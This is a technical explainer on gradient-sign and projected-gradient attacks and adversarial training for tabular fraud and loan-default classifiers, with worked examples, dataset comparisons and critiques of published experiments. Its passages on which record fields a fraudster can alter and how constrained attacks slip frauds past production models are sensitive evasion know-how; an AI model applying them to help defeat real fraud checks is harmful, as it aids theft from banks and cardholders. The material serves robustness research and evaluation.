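# Gradient-sign perturbations and adversarial training for tabular fraud classifiers: what they gain and where the gains stop

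## What does a fraud classifier see, and what does evading it mean?

A fraud classifier is a statistical model that scores payments, or applications for loans and accounts, by how likely they are to be fraudulent. Banks and payment companies train the model on past records with known outcomes, then use its scores to choose which new payments or applications to stop or investigate. Each record is a row in a table, with one column per feature, such as the amount, the hour, or the number of payments the card has made that day. Fraudsters control the values in some of these columns and have an incentive to change them until the score is low.

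An adversarial example is an input altered so that a trained classifier mislabels it while its true label stays the same. For example, a payment with a stolen card is still fraud after the thief lowers the amount. One proposed defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples against the model as it learns and train it to label them correctly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) generates these examples with little computation. In a single step, it changes every feature by the same amount, each in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. The method comes from image recognition, where an attacker can adjust any pixel, but much of the data a payment classifier receives is outside the fraudster's control.

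### From a card payment to an alert

In *Reproducible Machine Learning for Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Le Borgne, Siblini and Lebichot (2022) build a complete detection system on simulated card payments. The raw record of each payment holds little more than the amount, customer, merchant terminal and time. In one, customer 0 spends 54.72 at terminal 6569 at 08:51 on Monday 2 April 2018. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Romano and colleagues (2023) note from their work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai that online payments also carry data from the buyer's device, such as the IP address, which fraud systems use to estimate location.

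A model can do little with these raw fields. Terminal 6569 is not meaningfully greater than terminal 858, and a timestamp alone doesn't show whether the card is being used unusually often. Developers therefore compute engineered features, which are values derived from the raw fields and often from past transactions. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline feature transformation* uses fourteen of them alongside the amount. For this payment, the weekend and night indicators are both 0. Including this payment, the customer has made three payments in 24 hours, averaging 59.52, and four in seven days, averaging 75.54. Other features give the number of transactions at the terminal and the share that proved fraudulent. They cover windows that end a week before the payment, because frauds come to light only after a complaint or an investigation.

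Changing a raw field changes several of these columns together. If the customer had spent 27.36 instead, the 24-hour average would have dropped to 50.40 and the seven-day average to 68.70, while both counts would have stayed the same. The terminal's fraud history would not have changed either, because it depends on other people's payments.

In the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, the classifier runs after two faster checks. The terminal verifies the PIN, the card's status and the balance. Investigators' hand-written blocking rules then reject obvious cases, such as an internet purchase on an unsecured site. After authorising the payments that pass, the system computes the engineered features and applies the classifier, alongside further hand-written rules. The classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds the operator's threshold, the system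 raises an alert, and an investigator calls the cardholder and records whether the payment was genuine.

In that design, an alert comes too late to stop the payment that triggered it but protects the card's later payments, so a fraudster who evades the classifier can use the card for longer. Other systems hold the payment itself. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, a study from Sony, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) describe human reviewers who inspect risky transactions and approve or block them.

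### Trees and neural networks

Tree ensembles are a common choice for the classifier. A decision tree passes a record through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the amount exceeds 200, until it reaches a leaf that holds a score. A random forest averages the scores of many separately grown trees. XGBoost and LightGBM grow trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Tree ensembles work well with columns in different units, and Cartella and colleagues attribute the popularity of these models to their performance on imbalanced tables. Deep networks do not consistently beat them on typical tabular data, according to *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences on financial data.

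Combining trees can give worse results than using a single tree. On the real card data in the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Real-world data*, XGBoost and logistic regression did much better than single decision trees, but a random forest overfitted and did worse than a tree only two levels deep.

Le Borgne lists ensembles among the acknowledged essentials of card-fraud detection and neural networks among the promising strategies. Research on gradient-based attacks, however, focuses more on neural networks, because a network's score changes smoothly as a feature changes. This lets an attacker compute the gradient, the direction in which the score increases fastest. A tree ensemble's score is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so FGSM has no useful gradient to work with. Zeng and colleagues therefore run their gradient attack on a small network with two hidden layers and test XGBoost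 by other means. Their third model averages the fraud probabilities from logistic regression, XGBoost and the network. Evidence about gradient-sign training thus comes largely from a type of model that many fraud teams do not deploy, and applying it to tree ensembles requires separate support.

### Measuring detection when fraud is rare

Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) released *creditcard*, a dataset of 284,807 European card payments, of which 492 (0.17%) are frauds. A model that flags nothing is right about 99.83% of the payments. A hypothetical classifier that catches 394 of the frauds but wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate payments, or 2,843, is right about only 98.97%.

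| Metric | Definition | Flags nothing | Imaginary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct labels ÷ all payments | 99.83% | 98.97% |
| Recall | frauds flagged ÷ all frauds | 0% | 80.1% |
| Precision | frauds flagged ÷ all payments flagged | undefined | 12.2% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0 by convention | 0.21 |

The useless model has the higher accuracy. Precision is low even at a false-positive rate of 1%, because about seven in eight alerts concern honest customers.

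Recall, precision and F1 all depend on the threshold, which each business sets for itself. Researchers who want to compare models across thresholds usually report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate payments wrongly flagged, as the threshold falls. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate payment, so a random ranking gets 0.5. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Introduction* calls AUC the de facto standard but notes that there is no consensus on the right metric.

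Its weakness here is that most of the curve covers false-positive rates too high for any fraud team to handle. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-free metrics* gives the example of a week with 58,264 payments and a team that can check 100 a day. The team can check about 1% of them, so any false-positive rate above 1% produces more alerts than it can handle. In large live systems, the workable limit is nearer 0.1%.

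Partial AUC at a 1% false-positive rate measures only the area under the ROC curve between false-positive rates of 0 and 1%. Dividing that area by 0.01 gives the average recall over that range, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.005 for a random one. Some software instead rescales the result so that a random ranking gets 0.5, so a partial AUC is hard to interpret without knowing which convention produced it.

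PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, also concentrates on the top of the ranking. Researchers commonly compute it as average precision,

AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ,

where Rₙ and Pₙ are recall and precision at the n-th threshold. Suppose that two of ten payments are frauds and a classifier ranks them first and fourth. Precision is 1 when the first fraud appears and 2/4 when the other does, so the average precision is 0.75. The choice of metric can reverse a comparison. In the handbook's test an unlimited-depth decision tree beat a two-level tree on AUC, 0.788 to 0.763, and lost on average precision, 0.309 to 0.496.

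A random ranking has a PR-AUC equal to the fraud rate. However many payments are taken from the top of the ranking, the expected share of frauds among them is the same as in the whole dataset. Precision therefore stays at P/(P+N), where P is the number of frauds and N the number of legitimate payments, as recall goes from 0 to 1, so the area under the curve is also P/(P+N). For the European card data, this is about 0.0017. Because this baseline varies with the fraud rate, PR-AUC values from datasets with different fraud rates are not directly comparable.

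### Evasion and what the attacker knows

In Cartella and colleagues' definition, the attacker starts with a fraudulent transaction t that the model M flags, so that M(t) = 1, and looks for a change p such that M(t + p) = 0. Frauds that the model already misses do not count, and the altered record must be one that a fraudster could actually submit.

Whether an attempt succeeds depends on the threshold, which fraud teams usually set well below 0.5 because models trained on rare frauds give low scores to nearly everything. The Sony researchers demonstrated this on a public set of loan applications, treating rejected applications as frauds. Their XGBoost model had a tuned threshold of 0.192. Three standard attack algorithms used a default threshold of 0.5, so they stopped as soon as the score dropped below 0.5 and never evaded the model, which would have made it look robust to anyone running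 the unmodified software. When the researchers supplied the true threshold, all three succeeded every time.

Evasion changes the inputs to a trained model but not the model itself. It differs from poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from and which *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) places at the training and updating stage.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the full model and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit records and observe the output. Melo and colleagues separate black-box attackers who see only the decision from those who can see the scores. An outsider can also train a surrogate, a model that imitates the target, and attack that with full access. Few fraudsters will ever have a bank's model, so white-box tests are best read as a worst case. Keeping the model secret is still a weak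 defence. Cartella and colleagues prepared 44 altered frauds on a surrogate and submitted them to a production system, which accepted six without human review.

Researchers describe a defence by its clean performance, measured on unaltered records, and its robust performance, the same metric measured on records that a stated attack has altered. On Lending Club loans, the undefended network of Zeng and colleagues had a clean PR-AUC of 0.308 and a robust PR-AUC of 0.105. Defaults, the positive class, make up 20% of that dataset, so a random ranking would score 0.20. The worst possible ranking, with every default below every repaid loan, would score about 0.11, which means the attack had almost completely reversed the network's ranking. Because the attack had white-box access and could produce impossible records, the robust score measures the network's sensitivity rather than the losses a lender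 should expect.

### Four public datasets

Banks rarely publish transactions, and much of the research relies on the same few tables. Zeng and colleagues use four of them.

| Dataset | Records | Positive rate (PR-AUC of a random ranking) | What a positive is |
|---|---|---|---|
| European cards, 2013 | 284,807 | 0.17% (0.0017) | card fraud |
| IEEE-CIS | 590,540 | 3.5% (0.035) | online payment fraud |
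| Sparkov | 1,296,675 | 0.6% (0.006) | simulated card fraud |
| Lending Club | 1,340,968 | 20.0% (0.20) | loan default |

The European data are real and cover two days in September 2013. For confidentiality, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues replaced all the original features except time and amount with 28 principal components, each a weighted mixture of the original columns. An experimenter can still measure how much small numerical changes degrade a classifier under extreme imbalance. But a step along component V14 corresponds to no identifiable act by a fraudster, so the data cannot be used to test whether anyone could carry out the attack. The small number of frauds also makes the results noisy. Zeng and colleagues keep a tenth of the rows and test on a fifth of those, which leaves about ten frauds in the test set. Their clean PR-AUC of 0.683 has a standard deviation of 0.189 over three runs,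 which is too large to detect modest differences between defences.

The IEEE-CIS dataset is better for studying what a fraudster controls. Its 392 raw features include readable ones, such as the product code and card type, and opaque values that the payment platform computes. Researchers can hold the platform's columns fixed and let the attack change the rest. However, they have to guess which opaque columns would change with the payment, and they cannot recompute those columns.

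Every column in Sparkov, such as amount, merchant category, merchant location or the cardholder's state, has a plain meaning, so it is easy to tell whether an altered record is sensible. Sparkov's frauds follow the simulator's rules, so the data can be used to test a method but are not evidence of how real fraudsters behave or which features would reveal them.

Lending Club, a dataset of loans from an online lender, has no fraud label, but it is useful for studying attacks that must obey strict rules. The monthly instalment must follow from the loan amount, interest rate and term, and the fields a borrower reports are distinct from those a credit bureau supplies. The dataset provides only indirect evidence on fraud, because most people who default have not deceived anyone, and a borrower who asks for a smaller loan may really become more likely to repay. The true label might then change along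 with the record, and the altered application would no longer be an adversarial example.

Zeng and colleagues treat all four datasets as static tables, so changing one payment does not change the history behind any other. Melo and colleagues could update the engineered features in their real card dataset after each change, but that dataset is not public.

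## How does a gradient-sign perturbation change a transaction?

A classifier learns by reducing a loss, a number that grows as its predictions move away from the true labels. For a fraudulent transaction, the usual loss (cross-entropy) is −ln p, where p is the model's estimated probability of fraud. A p of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a p of 0.10 gives 2.30. During training, developers adjust the model to lower its loss on fixed data. A gradient attacker instead changes the transaction record to raise the fixed model's loss, which for a fraud means lowering p.

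### One step under a cap

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived FGSM from a straight-line approximation of the loss. Let x be the record, y its true label, θ the model's parameters and η the change to the record. For a small change,

L(θ, x + η, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ ηᵢgᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient for feature i, the rate at which the loss rises as that feature increases. The attacker may change each feature by at most ε, the perturbation budget, so every ηᵢ lies between −ε and ε.

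Under this cap, a change in one feature uses up none of the allowance for the others, so the attacker can maximise each term ηᵢgᵢ separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε. If it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the term adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. Doing this for all features at once gives the FGSM formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so a feature that barely affects the loss moves as far as the most influential one. Only a feature with a gradient of exactly zero stays unchanged, because sign(0) = 0. A limit on the total length of the change would instead concentrate the movement in the features with the largest gradients.

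### A worked example

Take an illustrative logistic regression with three standardised features, meaning that each value is a number of standard deviations above or below the feature's mean. The model adds up the weighted features to get a raw score z and converts it to a probability:

z = 0.9 × amount − 0.4 × hour + 1.1 × count − 2.5,  p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The count is the number of payments in the past 24 hours. For a fraudulent transaction, the gradient of the loss is −(1 − p) times the weights, so each component has the opposite sign to its weight. The attack therefore lowers the amount and the count and moves the hour later.

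| | Original | Weight | Loss gradient | After ε = 0.5 | After ε = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 1.8 | 0.9 | −0.16 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Hour | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.07 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 24-hour count | 2.0 | 1.1 | −0.20 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Raw score z | 1.52 | | | 0.32 | −0.16 |
| Fraud probability p | 0.82 | | | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The raw score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2.4ε. At a threshold of 0.5, the fraud evades detection once ε exceeds 1.52 / 2.4, or about 0.63. At a threshold of 0.192, the tuned value in the Sony team's loan model, evading detection would require an ε of about 1.23.

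For logistic regression the straight-line argument is exact because the raw score is linear in the features, so no other change within the cap lowers the score more than the gradient-sign perturbation does. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

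The direction of the change matters as much as its size. If the attacker chose the three signs at random with ε = 0.7, only one of the eight combinations would bring p below 0.5. On average, random signs would not change the raw score.

The number of features matters too. With 30 features of the same average weight, the raw score would fall by 24ε, so an ε of 0.063 would be enough. Goodfellow and colleagues used this accumulation to explain why changes too small to see can fool an image classifier, which may have hundreds or thousands of inputs. A fraud table with a few dozen columns has fewer terms to add up, so each column may have to move further.

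A small change in standardised units can also be a large change in the actual amount. In the European card data, the mean amount is 88.35 and the standard deviation is 250.12, according to notebook.community's *Advanced Logistic Regression in TensorFlow 2.0*. Converted back to original units, the example payment is about 539, and an ε of 0.7 reduces it to about 363.

### Many small steps

A neural network's gradient changes as the record's values change, so a direction that is best at the start may be wrong further along. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its FGSM version tends to cross many of the linear pieces that make up a network's output. The gradient at the original image describes only the first piece. FGSM still often works, but a long step can overshoot.

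For example, suppose that a network's raw score rises with the distance of the standardised amount from zero, so that unusually small payments look as suspicious as unusually large ones. Starting from an amount of 1.0, FGSM reduces the amount to lower the score. A single step with ε = 1.0 reaches zero, where the score is lowest, but a step with ε = 1.5 overshoots to −0.5, where the score is higher. A larger ε can therefore make FGSM less effective against a nonlinear model.

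Projected gradient descent (PGD) avoids much of this problem by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update in this form:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

The step size α is smaller than ε. If a step takes a feature outside the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest end of that range. In the overshooting example, four steps of 0.25 take the amount from 1.0 to zero, where the attack stops.

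On the three-feature logistic regression, PGD does no better than FGSM because the gradient's signs never change. With ε = 0.5 and α = 0.2, the first two steps lower the raw score from 1.52 to 1.04 and then to 0.56. The third step would move each feature 0.6 from its original value, so the projection limits the change to 0.5, and the score ends at 0.32, the same as with FGSM.

PGD often starts by drawing each feature's value uniformly at random from its allowed range. Running it from several starts lets the attacker search different parts of the loss surface and keep the point with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, even though the end points were far apart. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not find much better solutions. Their evidence comes from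 images, and they acknowledge that isolated points with higher loss could still exist.

In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) used both attacks on a neural network trained on credit-default data. Each feature could move by up to 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, enough to cross the whole allowed range from a random start. FGSM alone cut the AUC from 0.735 to 0.658, so even small changes can disturb a financial model's ranking when the attacker has its gradients.

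### Why an example can fool a second model

How well an attack transfers between two models depends on how similarly they respond to the same change. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, a perturbation built on one model also harms another if it points roughly in the direction that raises the second model's loss and ε is large enough.

Suppose a second logistic regression has weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 1.3 and the same bias. Its weight on the hour has the opposite sign to the first model's, and it gives the original payment a fraud probability of 0.79. The ε = 0.7 example built on the first model lowers the second model's raw score by 1.33, from 1.31 to −0.02, so the fraud narrowly evades the second model too. An attack built directly on the second model would have lowered the score by 1.47.

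Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear account by building adversarial digits on a neural network and giving them to two simpler models. When the original network and a linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which is confident only near points it has learned, the figure was 54.3%. Shared linear behaviour seems to explain much of the transfer, though the researchers noted it did not explain all of it.

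Transferred attacks are usually weaker than attacks on the target itself. Mądry and colleagues trained an image network on PGD examples that was 46% accurate under their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% accurate under transferred ones.

Gradient attacks can also work on tree ensembles through transfer. A tree has no useful gradient, but a perturbation computed on another model can still move a feature across one of the tree's split thresholds. If a tree flags payments with a standardised count above 1.5, it no longer flags the ε = 0.7 example, because the count has dropped from 2.0 to 1.3.

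### A test on card payments

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, tried this on the European card data. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest, adding synthetic frauds to offset the class imbalance, and applied FGSM to the test-set frauds that the logistic regression had caught. With ε = 2.2, the regression's recall fell from 0.92 to 0.56 and its precision from 0.17 to 0.11, while its accuracy stayed at 0.99. The random forest also misclassified 34 of the 36 altered frauds that the regression had missed.

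The counts behind these rates are uncertain. For the forest on unaltered records, Fok and colleagues report a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.95. But their confusion matrix, which counts the model's correct and incorrect labels, shows five honest payments flagged and no frauds missed, which would mean a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 1.00. The matrix most likely has its axes swapped. Correcting this gives a test set with 101 frauds, which also fits the other results, since catching 93 of 101 gives a recall of 0.92, catching 57 gives 0.56, and the difference is exactly 36. However, the researchers describe their test set as a stratified fifth of the data, which would contain about 98 frauds.

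#### What a change of 2.2 means

The attack moved every column by 2.2 in its original units, as shown by a fraudulent transaction that Fok and colleagues print in full. The amount fell from 19.73 to 17.53, and the time, which OpenML defines as seconds since the first payment in the dataset, rose by 2.2 seconds. Each of the 28 anonymised components also moved by 2.2, but they are on a very different scale, which can be compared using the standard deviations from notebook.community.

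| Column | Standard deviation | A change of 2.2, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 47,488 | 0.00005 |
| Amount | 250.12 | 0.009 |
| V1 | 1.96 | 1.1 |
| V5 | 1.38 | 1.6 |
| V28 | 0.33 | 6.7 |

The units of time and amount explain their tiny relative changes better than Fok and colleagues' interpretation that the attack targets the abstract components. If the researchers had standardised the columns first, the same ε would have changed the amount by about 550, taking this payment far below zero.

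The 2.2 budget is therefore negligible for the two readable columns and very large for some of the others. No real transaction is known to produce such changes in the anonymised components, so the result cannot be used to estimate how many frauds a criminal could get past the model.

#### Why did recall stop falling?

Recall fell as ε grew to 2.2, then stayed at 0.56 for larger values. With a linear model, recall on the attacked frauds should instead keep falling towards zero, because every increase in ε lowers all their raw scores by the same amount, and each score must eventually cross the threshold.

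Fok and colleagues suggest two explanations, but neither fits the experiment. The first is that large perturbations make records unrealistic and easier for anomaly detectors to catch, but the logistic regression included no anomaly detector. The second is that large perturbations carry records past the decision boundary in a way that no longer affects classification, but once a record has crossed a linear boundary in this direction, moving further only takes it deeper into the legitimate side.

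A numerical fault is more plausible. The gradient for a fraud contains the factor 1 − p. When the model is extremely confident, a computer may round p to exactly 1. The gradient is then zero, and FGSM leaves the record unchanged, however large ε is. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives the relative precision as 2⁻²³ for 32-bit numbers and 2⁻⁵² for 64-bit numbers. At those precisions, the gradient would vanish at raw scores above about 16 and 36, respectively.

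This fault has misled researchers before. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes an image experiment in which nearly every entry in the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the network's raw scores by a constant, which does not change its decisions, made the attack work.

For the card experiment, vanishing gradients remain an inference, because Fok and colleagues report neither raw scores nor gradients. Two details are consistent with it. The printed perturbations differ from 2.2 by less than a millionth, which is about the rounding error expected from 32-bit numbers. Some components also take extreme values, which can produce very high scores. V1, for example, goes as low as −56, nearly 29 standard deviations below its mean. On the other hand, the explanation requires that as many as 57 of the 93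 detected frauds scored high enough for the gradient to vanish.

Clipping is another possibility. The documentation for Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.estimators.classification.scikitlearn* describes an optional setting that keeps features between a minimum and a maximum, but Fok and colleagues do not mention using it. Limits as wide as the data's own range would still have let many scores fall well beyond the point where recall stopped.

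A simple rerun could settle the matter. For logistic regression, the attacker can move each feature against the sign of its weight without computing the loss. More generally, *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) recommends computing gradients from raw scores when predictions are too confident. If recall then fell towards zero, the plateau would be an artefact of the software. Until someone runs that check, 0.56 can't be treated as a floor on the model's recall under attack.

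#### How strong is the transfer result?

The forest misclassified 34 of the 36 examples it received (94%), but the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 98%, and it does not cover variation between datasets, splits or forests. The logistic regression had also already misclassified all 36 examples. Fok and colleagues apparently attacked 93 frauds in total, and the forest misclassified about 37% of those.

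The experiment also lacks a random-noise control. Moving every component by 2.2, which is 6.7 standard deviations for V28, puts a record far from most of the training data. The forest might classify such a record as legitimate whichever way the components moved. To test this, the researchers could have randomly added or subtracted 2.2 in each column of the same frauds. A much lower success rate for the random changes would indicate that the gradient's direction transferred to the forest, while a similar rate would mean that large changes are enough to cause the misclassifications.

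## Which altered records could a fraudster submit?

A gradient-sign perturbation treats every column as a separate number that the attacker can set freely. Few columns in a payment or loan record work that way, because some hold categories, some depend on other columns, and many are set by the bank. FGSM and PGD therefore often produce records that no fraudster could submit. Counting these records as successful attacks overstates the danger, but discarding them afterwards can understate it just as badly.

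### Rules a gradient step breaks

Neural networks usually receive a category as a one-hot block, which has one column per option, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. If a Visa card is (1, 0, 0), an FGSM step with ε = 0.1 might turn it into (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), which doesn't match any card type. A step can also give a whole-number field an impossible value, such as 2.4 payments made today. Payment amounts can't be negative, but a step in standardised units can take a small one below zero.

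Other rules link columns to each other. A borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts, and a loan's monthly instalment follows from the amount, interest rate and term. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from phishing-website detection of an altered record that breaks such a rule, in which 100% of a page's links are empty and 20% lead to other sites.

Engineered features depend on other records as well as on the raw fields in their own row. As the example of customer 0 showed, lowering the amount also lowers the 24-hour and seven-day averages. FGSM would instead move all three columns by the same number of standard deviations, possibly in different directions. An attack can avoid this by changing only raw fields and recomputing the engineered features, as Melo and colleagues do.

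Finally, the institution controls some columns outright, such as a credit bureau's record of past defaults. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) call this immutability and treat it as a fourth kind of constraint, alongside a feature's type, range and relationships with other features.

Researchers often enforce only some of these rules. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, found that relationships between features received the least attention, with 28 studies enforcing them. Only 13 studies covered mutability, structure and relationships together. In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) illustrate a minor change to a German loan application with an example meant to look realistic. It raises the duration from 24 to 31.3 months and lowers the applicant's age from 64 to 58.6. An applicant might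 lie about age, but a lender can check it against an identity document.

### Valid records and reachable records

An altered record matters only if it is valid (feasibility) and the particular fraudster could produce it (capability). An application with a spotless credit history is valid, but the applicant cannot edit the credit bureau's file. A fraudster can choose which type of card to use, but a record that lists the card as nine-tenths Visa is invalid.

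Capability alone can defeat an attack. In the logistic-regression example, suppose that the fraudster can choose the amount and the hour but cannot undo payments already made on the card. With the count frozen at 2.0 and ε = 0.7, the raw score becomes

z = 0.9 × 1.1 − 0.4 × 0.2 + 1.1 × 2.0 − 2.5 = 0.61,

which gives a fraud probability of 0.65. At a threshold of 0.5 the model still flags the payment, whereas the unrestricted attack had brought the probability down to 0.46.

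Each unit of ε now lowers the raw score by 1.3 instead of 2.4, so evasion takes an ε of about 1.17 instead of 0.63. On the European data's scale, the fraudster would have to cut the payment from about 539 to 246, whereas cutting it to 380 would have been enough before. At the stricter threshold of 0.192, the required ε is about 2.27, and the amount would have to fall to −30. Payments can't be negative, so the equal-step attack has no valid solution at that threshold.

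### Repairing the record inside the attack

An attacker who knows the rules can build them into the search. Masking deals with capability. A mask m holds a 1 for every column the attacker can change and a 0 for every other column, and multiplying the proposed step Δ by it cancels the forbidden changes. Projection deals with feasibility by rewriting the record after each step so that it obeys the rules again. Added to PGD's own return to the allowed range, Π_ε, the loop used by Zeng and colleagues becomes

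xₜ₊₁ = Π_rules( Π_ε( xₜ + m ⊙ Δₜ ) ),

where ⊙ means multiplying column by column.

For a one-hot block z₁, …, z_K, the projection sets the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0:

Π(z)ⱼ = 1 if j = argmaxₖ zₖ, and 0 otherwise.

This turns (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) back into (1, 0, 0). With ε = 0.1 it always restores the original category, because the original entry cannot fall below 0.9 and no other can rise above 0.1. Switching to another category would take an ε above 0.5.

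For a loan, the projection overwrites the instalment with the value that the other fields imply:

instalment = L · r(1 + r)ᵀ / ((1 + r)ᵀ − 1),

where L is the amount borrowed, r the monthly interest rate and T the term in months. A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of 332.14. If a gradient step lowers the loan to 9,800 but raises the instalment to 340, the projection replaces 340 with 325.50. A filter that only checked the finished record would have discarded it, although one corrected field could have made it valid. An attack that moves the four fields independently will almost never satisfy the equation by chance.

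Simonetto and colleagues measured the effect of such repairs on Lending Club loans, using 10 relationship rules and treating 19 features as immutable. They attacked only bad loans that the model had caught, and they counted invalid records as failed attacks. LowProFool, a gradient attack that ignores relationships, lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points across five networks. Their own attack, CAPGD, a version of PGD with adaptive step sizes and a repair after every step, cut accuracy from 66–70% to 0.2–55.5%. On one of the networks, removing the repeated repair weakened the attack, raising accuracy from 6.3% to 30.4%. Removing it made almost no difference on their phishing and hospital datasets, so the benefit depends on the rules involved.

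A gradient attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's strength. On botnet traffic with 360 rules, CAPGD did not lower the accuracy of any of the five networks. MOEVA, an evolutionary search that needs no gradients, lowered the accuracy of one of them from 96.1% to zero.

As an alternative to argmax projection, Ben-Tov and colleagues sum each category's gradient over successive steps and switch the whole field to the category with the largest total. Their attack also scales each step to the feature's range and rounds whole-number fields. On phishing data, 77.7% of its examples fooled the classifier and satisfied the relationship rules, though the attack had no access to those rules, compared with 3.3% for ordinary PGD. The researchers tuned the attacks separately instead of holding them to one budget, so the gap does not isolate the effect of handling data types.

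### Where the rules come from

In these experiments, a record counts as "feasible" if it passes the rules someone has supplied, which can be too loose or too strict. Ben-Tov and colleagues used software to mine rules from a bank's marketing data. Their best set accepted 88.3% of genuine records and rejected 75.1% of the records they had altered to break a known rule. A much larger set rejected all the rule-breaking records but accepted only 14.4% of the genuine ones.

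Some apparent rules only describe patterns that are common in the data. For example, the researchers used as ground truth a rule that students must be single and no older than 35. It holds for 99.8% of the bank's records, but a married 40-year-old student could still become a customer. An evaluator who enforced this rule would exclude a change that a fraudster could make.

The mined rules also missed real limits. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to rebuild 11 live phishing pages to match the altered records, but managed to do so and evade the detector for at most about 55% of the pages. The rules captured the fact that a web address cannot contain more digits than characters, but not the subtler dependencies between different proportions of links. Limiting the number of altered features worked as well as adding the mined rules.

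### Attacks on loan applications

Cartella and colleagues added validity and editability constraints to three attacks that query the model instead of using its gradients. Their software corrects each proposed change according to the field's data type, for example by rounding values in integer fields and setting negative amounts to zero. An editability vector masks the fields a fraudster cannot edit, so they keep their original values. These include fields the system calculates, such as the total a customer has borrowed in the past.

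They also allowed for the investigators who review suspicious cases. They searched for the smallest successful change, but weighted each field differently when measuring size. A field that investigators check has weight α + βv, where v is the field's importance to the model and α and β are constants. An unchecked field has weight β(1 − v). A change therefore counts least when it is made to an unchecked field that matters to the model.

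On the German loan data, the researchers assumed that investigators check 10 of the 20 fields and that applicants cannot alter four: credit history, personal status and sex, other debtors or guarantors, and age. Type correction reduced the share of invalid values produced by HopSkipJump, one of the three attacks, from 87.0% to zero. Using the weighted distance in the Boundary attack, another of the three, cut the number of changes to checked fields from 592 to 214 across 82 applications, or from about seven per application to fewer than three. Preventing the attack from changing the four unalterable fields raised the total only slightly, to 228.

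All three attacks still succeeded every time. The restrictions left 16 fields open, and the attacks could change those fields by any amount. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's checking account lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127, below the threshold of 0.192. This result assumes that an applicant could misstate that field, which a bank may be able to verify.

### One attack under four protocols

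Zeng and colleagues tested how much these choices affect the results by running CAPGD on the same small neural network under four protocols. The unconstrained protocol applies none of the rules. The filtered protocol removes the invalid records from those altered records. The projected protocol repairs each record after every step, using the instalment formula on Lending Club and the one-hot projection on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov. The projected-and-masked protocol also freezes columns the attacker can't control. Every attack took ten steps with ε = 0.1.

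The table gives the average number of feasible flips, meaning valid records whose predicted label the attack changed, followed by PR-AUC in brackets.

| Protocol | Lending Club | IEEE-CIS | Sparkov |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – (0.308) | – (0.433) | – (0.626) |
| Unconstrained | 3.7 (0.105) | 0 (0.075) | 0 (0.005) |
| Filtered afterwards | 3.7 (0.306) | 0 (0.433) | 0 (0.626) |
| Projected | 2,071.0 (0.105) | 93.7 (0.079) | 17.0 (0.440) |
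| Projected and masked | 2,832.3 (0.105) | 4.3 (0.412) | 13.0 (0.501) |

On Lending Club, an attacker who recomputed the instalment and changed only permitted fields would find 2,832 successful attacks. Someone who instead filtered out rule-breaking records from the results would find fewer than four within the same budget, and might call the network safe. On the European card data, which served as a control, filtering changed nothing because the anonymised columns have no rules to break.

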